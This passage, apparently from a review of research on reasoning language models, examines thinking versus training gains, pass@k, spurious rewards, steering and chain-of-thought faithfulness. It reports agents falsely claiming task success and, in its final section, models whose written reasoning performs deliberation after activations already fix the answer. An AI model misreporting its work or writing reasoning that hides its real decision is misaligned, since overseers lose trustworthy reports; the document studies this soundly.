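The same problem underlies the disagreement between Epoch AI and Ord about why Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to reasoning training and to thinking at deployment, while Ord attributes most of it to longer output.

Epoch AI measured the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one's score. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to scores within a family of models, found the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute the older model had used. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, the gain was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. To separate the effect of thinking at deployment from that of training, Epoch AI divided the gain with thinking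 by the gain without it. The two effects multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times 3.2.

Ord used the same test results but plotted scores against output length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time output length doubles, so they lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The older model's score falls a little below that line. Ord attributes this gap to training, because it is the improvement at equal length, and attributes the rise along the line to longer output.

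| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the total gain is 34 points (6 + 28), of which the 28 points make up 82%. The longest outputs on these problems were about 30 times as long as the older model's.

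The biggest reason for the disagreement is where each analysis draws the line between training and thinking. Epoch AI draws it at thinking off, so it credits training with the benefit of the newer model's longer visible responses, which were two to three times the length of the older one's. On Ord's line, 28 points correspond to a 30-fold increase in length, so an increase by a factor of k is worth

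$$28\times\frac{\log k}{\log 30}$$

points. That is 5.7 points for a doubling and 9.0 for a tripling. Adding these to the 6 points at equal length gives training between 12 and 15 of the 34 points, and leaves between 56% and 66% for thinking. The step from 82% to this range covers at least half the distance to Epoch AI's even split, with no change in the data. The calculation assumes that the newer model's no-thinking score lies on the line and that the general figure of two to three times holds for this test.

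The choice of units accounts for some of the rest. On an S-shaped curve, gaining a percentage point takes a larger multiple of compute near the bottom than in the middle. With the standard logistic curve, going from 10% to 20% takes the same multiple as going from 20% to 36%. If training caused the first rise and thinking the second, they would contribute equally when measured in compute, but thinking would account for 62% of the gain in points. Near the top the effect reverses, and going from 64% to 80% takes the same multiple as going from 80% to 90%. The choice of units therefore matters most on the mock AIME, where the older model started close to zero. Ord also tried S-shaped trend lines there, and longer output still accounted for much more of the gain than training did.

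Like Epoch AI, Ord counts any interaction between training and thinking as a benefit of thinking. He says that reinforcement learning taught the newer model to make productive use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long, but he attributes all 28 points to the length. If the older model had written 30 times as much and gained nothing, none of the 28 points would exist without the training. His figure can still help someone decide whether to pay for long outputs, because those points disappear when the outputs are short, but it doesn't measure how much the training mattered.

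Finally, both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which may be wrong. Epoch AI bases this assumption on Anthropic's description of the newer model, with thinking off, as an upgraded version of the older one. An upgrade could include better data or other training. If it did, both analyses credit too much of the gain to reasoning training. Ord points out that this would strengthen his conclusion. It would also shift Epoch AI's even split toward thinking at deployment.

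The evidence suggests that longer output was the larger cause of the gain in points on these tests, and that its advantage was smallest on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models, released in 2024 and early 2025. Ord thinks the more important comparison is between successive generations of reasoning models, and he notes that outsiders can't easily make it because each new release also brings improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning.

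### Tasks on which thinking adds little or hurts

Thinking helps most in mathematics. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did essentially no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined. In one of these, the model has to guess where a photograph was taken, and thinking for longer can't help if it doesn't recognise the landmark.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple operations with letters. The models had to return a single result in a fixed format, so with thinking off they had little room to write out steps, which makes this close to a test of direct answers. One task was to decide whether a string reads the same backwards. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 hybrid model, saw zero, one or four solved examples before each question.

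| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when the prompt contained no solved examples but hurt when it did. With four examples, nearly all of the loss came from the model rejecting real palindromes. It recognised 91% of them with thinking off and 77% with it on. Larni and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning introduces variation into answers that were already reliable, but they did not test this. The solved examples may also have conflicted with the request to think first, because they gave each answer immediately after its question.

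Google's Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without thinking on the four easiest tasks, where it was already close to perfect. One of these was counting the letters in a word, which is harder when the word is split into several tokens, because a model doesn't see the letters inside a token. Across all the models tested without thinking, accuracy on this task fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Across those tested with thinking, it fell only from 100% to 75%. The two groups contained different models, so the gap isn't a clean measure of thinking's effect, but it makes sense that thinking would help, because adding up the letters in six tokens takes several steps, and spelling the word out lets the model work through them in text.

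On tasks with images, thinking makes some answers worse. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight vision-language model to operate a phone by choosing the next tap or swipe from a screenshot. In 52.1% of cases its answer was correct with or without thinking, and in another 14.5% it was correct only without thinking. Thinking can therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, so a small average difference may hide many gains and losses that cancel out. These figures alone don't establish that thinking lowered accuracy overall, because that also depends on how many answers were correct only with thinking.

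Their remedy was to leave the thinking out of half of the initial training examples, then use GRPO to train the model when to think. On geometry problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 61% using 112 tokens per response, compared with 44% and 1,069 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The first model had also been trained on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, and the second apparently had not, so skipping the thinking can't explain the whole 17-point difference.

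Thinking also fails to correct some errors of judgment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how models weigh sources that contain statistics, some of them impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B treated sources with impossible numbers almost exactly like those with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. A model that misses the problem at the start may reason from the false number.

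A small gap between the two modes shows that thinking adds little at deployment on these tasks. It doesn't support the learned behaviour account, because a model that had never been through reasoning training might do them just as well. No one has reported that comparison for the palindromes or the phone.

### Mathematics and agentic coding

In a mathematics competition, a model has only the question and its own writing to work from. Turning off thinking removes most of its written steps, and this lowered Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 by 39 points. A coding agent, by contrast, opens a file, makes a change, runs the tests and reads the error message before it decides what to do next. Even without a thinking block, it can build on the text of every command and result. The results also contain information that the model could not get by thinking, such as the line on which the program crashed.

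With thinking off, an agent that needs 40 tool calls to fix a bug can still use each result in the next call, which extends the computation just as written steps do. Both the in-context account and the learned behaviour account would therefore predict that turning thinking off hurts agentic coding less than mathematics, so finding this result would not decide between them.

Evidence from other agents partly supports this. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to write down their reasoning before every step. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and other models, and handled shop orders, airline bookings and phone settings. The extra reasoning did not consistently improve their results. These tasks depend heavily on what the agent asks and tells the customer, who does not see the agent's private reasoning.

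Thinking can also replace a useful action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model that directs other tools did worse with thinking on. In one kind of failure, it worked through a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never called the code tool that it used correctly with thinking off. In another, it concluded that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. The search agents in the previous section similarly thought for longer and made fewer searches.

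Thinking seems to help models choose tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested two versions of a model, one that thinks and one that doesn't, on 309 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Both could click and type, and in one condition they could also call software functions directly. Adding the functions raised the success rate of the thinking version and lowered that of the other. The version without thinking ignored the spreadsheet functions, sometimes called functions that didn't exist, and wrongly reported success on 33% of the tasks, against 22% for the thinking version. The two versions were trained separately, though, so the difference combines the effect of thinking at each step with whatever each version had learned.

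Physical tasks show the same division between planning and acting. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with thinking turned on as they controlled simulated agents. Perception and planning improved, but success fell on tasks that needed precise movement, such as lining up with an object.

If coding agents behave like these, thinking should matter most when the agent must plan a change across many files or choose among tools, and least when it can run the tests and see the results. A fair comparison would have to record tool calls as well as tokens, because an agent with thinking off might reach the same score by running the tests twice as often.

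## What reinforcement learning changes inside the model

Comparing a model's scores with thinking on and off can't show whether training gave it new abilities or made it use old ones more often. On the elicitation account, the base model could already do most of what the trained model does. Researchers have tested this by giving base models many attempts at each problem and by changing the activations that pass between a model's layers.

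### Many attempts at each problem

Pass@k is noisy if researchers sample only k answers per problem. They usually sample a larger number, n, count the correct answers, c, and work out the chance that k answers picked at random from the n would include at least one correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose 2 of a model's 10 answers to a problem are right. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

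Which of two models looks better can depend on k. This invented example has one easy and one hard problem.

| | Easy problem, success per try | Hard problem, success per try | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model does nearly three times as well on a single try. But given 256 tries, it usually fails to solve the hard problem even once, while the base model almost always solves it at least once.

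Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
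|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on new problems when it had one try, but slightly reduced the number it could solve in 256 tries. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On AIME 2024, a base model of the same size solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

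This is unsurprising, because GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sampled response is wrong. This experiment sampled only eight responses per problem, so training almost never rewarded a very rare solution. Updates from other problems also change the same weights and may make the rare solution even rarer.

Distillation doesn't have this restriction, because the teacher supplies the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested.

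A model with hundreds of tries can get some answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To test whether guessing explained the base model's results, Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME problems that it could sometimes get right without written steps, and the pattern remained. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved and whose reasoning they could judge, five had at least one sound solution. The base model still caught up in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

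### Longer training and sounder reasoning

One reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe the evidence from *ProRL*, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning. Its developers found new reasoning patterns after training and suspected that earlier runs had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. But they also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. In Yue and colleagues' own runs, pass@256 kept falling as training continued, though those runs covered only mathematics.

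AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project that Wen and colleagues cite, is a stronger counterexample. Its developers reported higher pass@k after training for k up to 1,024, and the gap on LiveCodeBench persisted. The LiveCodeBench result conflicts with Yue and colleagues' programming results and is hard to dismiss as guessing. The dispute was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claimed gains beyond the base model.

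Wen and colleagues instead used a different measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

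The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it disappeared on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The judging is another weakness, because solutions had to be both accurate and complete to pass, and base models often write carelessly. A solution that skipped steps could fail even if the method was right, so the trained model may have gained partly by writing more clearly. However, when Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand on the hardest problems, they found that the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning.

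They also proved a result about why training should favour sound reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning and β the chance after incorrect reasoning. With a large group, the average GRPO advantages approach

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for correct reasoning},\qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for incorrect reasoning}$$

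where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favours correct reasoning whenever it leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. But it may do so slowly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model was soon answering most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every try, yet many of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

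This proof is compatible with elicitation, because it only concerns reasoning that the model already samples. If p is zero, training has nothing to reinforce. The dispute is about how rare a solution can be before it makes no sense to say the base model "has" it. A user who can't check answers doesn't benefit from one correct solution among 256, so for that user the rise from 10% to 28% on a single try is a real improvement. That improvement is in the weights, which training changed so that the model makes better choices about what to write. All these tests let the models write out their reasoning, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the models had to answer without doing so.

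### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, a model might improve even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
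| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

In one model family, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, but they rarely helped other families. Only rewarding correct answers produced significant gains in OLMo2 models, and random rewards did not improve most Llama models.

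Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math learned in pre-training to write Python code as it works through a problem, although it can't run the code. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with any of the spurious rewards, about 90% or more contained code. This shift can't explain the whole gain. If every response had contained code and code responses had stayed 60.9% accurate, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

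In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clip. Suppose the clip stops rewarding changes of more than 20% from a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20% without exceeding 100%, so the clip never stops an upward push, but it stops downward pushes once the probability has fallen to 72%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so on balance the clip favours tokens that were already likely. For a token with a probability of 5%, the clip works in both directions, so this bias doesn't arise.

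Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that, under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two further explanations. One is that random rewards harm stronger models less, and some studies find gains outside the Qwen family. The other is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the pre-training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the Qwen model has also memorised answers, training may simply make it recall them more often, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests.

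The results on newer problems fit the contamination explanation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The outcome of reinforcement learning depends on what the model already knows, as an experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows. Two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pre-training and one from after a further stage of training, were trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, and neither luck in the rewards nor better responses could explain the difference.

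Training may not even be necessary for such gains. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported that adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. No weights changed, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what a good prompt can achieve without training.

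Correct rewards still did best in nearly every comparison, so these results don't show that rewards are useless. But given these results, a large gain on an old mathematics test, particularly with a Qwen2.5 model, is poor evidence that the model learned to reason during reinforcement learning.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

A more direct test of elicitation is to make a base model reason like its trained version without changing its weights. Researchers can do this by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it writes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found that adding or subtracting such vectors in distilled reasoning models made behaviours like backtracking more or less common.

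Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to base models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They first used patterns in a trained model's activations to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then found a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the trained model would.

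They then ran the two models together. The base model writes the text, and the trained model also predicts each next token. Only when the predictions differ, software classifies the kind of reasoning in the trained model's activations and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. Some results on MATH-500 are below.

| Base model | Trained version | How it was trained | Base alone | Base with steering | Trained version |
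|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across four model sizes and three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. The software steered only 5% to 12% of tokens in the models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation teaches it new kinds.

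Several controls support the method. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, normal steering closed about 77% of the gap, but steering with the kind of reasoning chosen at random closed only 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Steering closed 76% of the gap on average, but only 49% to 60% on the two harder tests for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The base model also had help, because the trained model decided at every disagreement whether and how to intervene. Making those decisions may take much of the skill. If mathematical skill is mostly knowing when to check a result, then reinforcement learning taught most of it.

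Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for distilled models may be low either because distillation changed how those models reason or because the method failed to find the right vectors. In either case, QwQ-32B was trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, and its results look like those of the distilled models, so findings from models trained purely with reinforcement learning may not apply to products that combine the two.

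### Training with an empty thinking block

Training can bring out something more specific in a hybrid model, which already has a complete thinking mode. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, always with an empty thinking block. They tested the models in the same mode on 90 AIME problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Before this training, the same model scored 74% with thinking on.

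In this run, the model's visible responses nearly tripled in length, and phrases such as "wait" became ten times as common. Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage, meaning that the model draws on abilities from its thinking mode in a mode that is not supposed to use them.

To see whether the model had also changed internally, they first had the original model read the same responses twice, once as the contents of a thinking block and once after an empty block. The average difference between the two sets of activations at the middle layer gives a direction, **v**, from no-thinking mode to thinking mode. They then measured how far training had moved the activations in no-thinking mode, **δ**, and calculated

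$$\alpha=\frac{\boldsymbol\delta\cdot\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means movement as large as the full difference between the modes. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.56, the 4-billion one 0.40 and the smallest 0.21. The largest model's activations also moved about as far in other directions, and that movement could be unrelated to thinking mode.

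A model that had learned new methods might look like one that is thinking, so Zhu and colleagues made three kinds of change to their models' weights, activations and attention to find out where the gain came from.

### Exaggerating what training did

Zhu and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that software adds to them. This makes it easy to exaggerate the effect of training. If $W_0$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta W$ for the change, they ran the model with weights

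$$W_0+c\,\Delta W$$

for various values of c, without any more training. They did this with the changes after 15 and 67 training steps.

| Training steps | c | Accuracy | Average tokens | Responses finished within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 19% | 3,500 | 100% |
| 15 | 7 | 68% | 18,900 | 68% |
| 67 | 1 | 43% | 7,700 | 100% |
| 67 | 3 | 72% | 19,200 | 82% |
| 67 | 5 | 42% | 28,400 | 34% |

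Fifteen training steps had barely improved the model, but multiplying their effect by seven raised its accuracy to 68%. The steps probably began to activate an ability the model already had, rather than teaching it that much mathematics, and the multiplication activated it further. The best score, 72%, is just below the original model's 74% with thinking.

The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although the software had already closed the block before the response began. The original model never did this in 1,260 no-thinking responses, and the reward didn't depend on it. When the 67-step change was tripled, the marker appeared in half of the responses, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in ordinary thinking mode.

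Zhu and colleagues tried the values of c on the same 90 problems they report results on, so the highest scores are somewhat inflated. Scores never passed 74%, but this is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems, because large values of c make the model ramble until it runs out of tokens, and those unfinished responses count as wrong.

### Swapping part of the activations

The second intervention left the trained weights alone and changed a small part of the activations, much as Liu and Honavar did when they subtracted the shift towards thinking. At each layer of Qwen3-8B, the activations for a token consist of 4,096 numbers. Zhu and colleagues looked for eight directions in that space that best separate the two modes, using only the original model and training questions. They then ran the trained and original models side by side on the same tokens. At nearly every layer, they replaced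 the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original model's:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{trained}}\leftarrow\mathbf h_{\text{trained}}+QQ^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf h_{\text{original}}-\mathbf h_{\text{trained}})$$

**h** is the vector of activations, and the columns of Q are the eight directions. The components of **h** outside these directions keep the trained model's values. In fresh samples drawn for this experiment, the original model scored 18.9% and the trained model scored 41.1%, a gain of 22.2 points. The reverse swap gave the original model the trained model's values along the eight directions.

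| Directions swapped | Share of the gain removed from the trained model | Share of the gain passed to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight along which activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random ones | −3% | 10% |
| Only the average difference between modes | 22% | Not tested |

With the first swap, the trained model's accuracy fell to 24.4% and its responses shrank from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. The random directions show that swapping activations isn't harmful in itself. The directions of greatest variation are a stricter control because they matter for many things the model does. Swapping those removed less than a third as much of the gain as the first swap did.

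Zhu and colleagues chose the number of directions, the layers and the main comparison before they saw any AIME results, which makes this the most convincing of their experiments. But each condition had only 180 responses, two per problem. The difference between the first two rows for the trained model is 21 correct answers, and just sampling the same models again changed accuracy by about two points.

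They also steered the original model towards its own thinking mode, without reinforcement learning. Full-strength steering raised its accuracy in no-thinking mode from 19% to 60%, well above the trained model's 43%, with responses averaging 15,800 tokens. At half strength, the steered model used about as many words like "wait" as the trained model but scored only 29%. Training had therefore done more than add reflective phrases. The trained model may have learned to reflect at better moments, or learned something unrelated to thinking.

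### How the model detects the empty block

Thinking and no-thinking modes differ only in the prompt. In no-thinking mode, the prompt ends with four tokens that form an empty thinking block, and these tokens can affect the response only through attention. Each layer divides its attention among heads, which draw on different parts of the earlier text. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the heads put almost no attention on the empty block, and only seven put 10% or more of their attention on it.

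When Zhu and colleagues stopped the 5% of heads that attend most to the block from attending to it, the original model moved 78% of the way towards thinking mode on the same scale. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads moved it 3%. A few heads are therefore mostly responsible for keeping thinking off.

Training seems to act on these heads. Zhu and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with the same head's output from the trained model. A single head produced 44% of the shift towards thinking, and it is one of the two heads that attend most to the empty block. Results were similar for the other two model sizes. However, the models only read recorded text in these tests, so the tests measured how the activations shift but not how much accuracy depends on that shift.

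### Why a reward for correct answers brings thinking back

The training does not directly reward thinking. To find out why the model still moved toward it, Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses from the original Qwen3-8B to each of 256 training questions and arranged them in groups of five, as in training. They scored how much each response resembled thinking by comparing how probable the original model found it in thinking mode and in non-thinking mode.

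Within a group of five responses, correct ones resembled thinking slightly more than wrong ones did. The difference was about three percentile points, and it was in the same direction however many of the five were correct. The correct responses that most resembled thinking also tended to come from hard questions, where only one response in five is correct and GRPO gives it the largest advantage.

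They then computed a single GRPO update from these responses, which moved the activations slightly towards thinking mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the movement reversed, and when they reinforced every response equally, it almost disappeared. The movement towards thinking mode therefore comes from rewarding correct answers in particular. Responses with more checking are right a little more often, so each update slightly favours them, and this effect can build up over many updates.

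### When a no-thinking score rises

Qwen3-8B's score with its thinking off rose from 17% to 43%. The experiments suggest that most of this gain came from the model starting to reason in its visible response. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model had internalised its reasoning and could do without written steps.

Some of the gain may still be real learning. Swapping the eight directions left a quarter of the gain, and half-strength steering fell 14 points short of the trained model. Showing internalisation would require a model to improve without writing more or when it has to answer directly. Zhu and colleagues did not test their models under either condition.

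Their findings also come from one model family, 90 competition problems and small adapters trained briefly. Training all the weights for longer could teach a model more new abilities. Leakage is also more likely in Qwen3 because Alibaba had already trained it to think at length. A base model has no thinking mode to reactivate, so the pass@k and steering results are more direct evidence of where that ability first came from.

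## Cutting, editing and replacing the written reasoning

Training with an empty thinking block raised Qwen3-8B's score, and the model also began writing far more in its visible response. It probably used that text, but a model can also write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. To check, researchers cut, edit or replace the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Their results can support three different conclusions, which people often confuse.

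| What is true of the reasoning | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| It is unnecessary | Accuracy stays the same when all of it is gone |
| It is longer than needed | Accuracy survives some shortening but falls when all of it is gone |
| It is necessary, but not for its literal meaning | Accuracy falls when it is gone but survives when unrelated text takes its place |

A model can skip its reasoning without performing worse only if that reasoning is unnecessary. A model that writes too much, or that benefits from its text for reasons other than its meaning, still has to write something at deployment, as the in-context computation account predicts.

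### Early answers and planted mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predated reasoning models and whose chains of thought averaged only four sentences. In one test, they cut the chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the chat model continued from there.

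One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The model clearly used its written reasoning on this question. When the planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

Each score below is an average over all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut or changed the text. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and 1 means it always did.

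| Test | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

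The model barely needed its written reasoning on ARC Easy but did need it on AQuA, where its answer often changed in the last two sentences of the reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of their eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models of the same size changed their answers less often when there were fewer numbers to add. So whether a model needs its reasoning seems to depend on how hard the problem is for that model.

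*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) supports this with 28,584 continuations of altered reasoning. On easy tasks, the models still reached the correct answer, but on hard ones they followed the altered reasoning even when it was wrong. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the paper's statistical analysis could explain, and the kind of alteration accounted for 0.8%. The effect of difficulty was stronger in a weaker model, but training a model to reason partly offset it.

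However, an unchanged answer after a planted mistake could mean either that the model ignored the text or that it found the mistake and corrected it. Reasoning models often check their steps, so the second possibility matters more for them than it did for Lanham and colleagues' chat model.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Researchers can do without a planted mistake if they can tell what the model would answer at each point. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict which of four choices the model would eventually pick. A probe that read one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that combined information from all the tokens so far.

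They also interrupted the models and forced them to answer. Finally, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning up to the same point and judge whether it had settled on an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can identify one in the text, the tested model is writing as though the question were open when its activations already indicate one choice.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the reader matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, all three methods started near chance. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning with how fast the reader's did, where a value near 0 means that the two rose at the same rate.

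| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The effect of difficulty is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, which seems to reach some answers early even on hard questions. The agreement between the probe and the forced answers supports the probe's results, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, but a forced answer comes from the model's own layers.

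In one MMLU response, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final choice with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another response, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe predicted the answer for Python 2 until the reasoning covered how Python 3 differs. The written answer and the probe's prediction then changed at about the same time.

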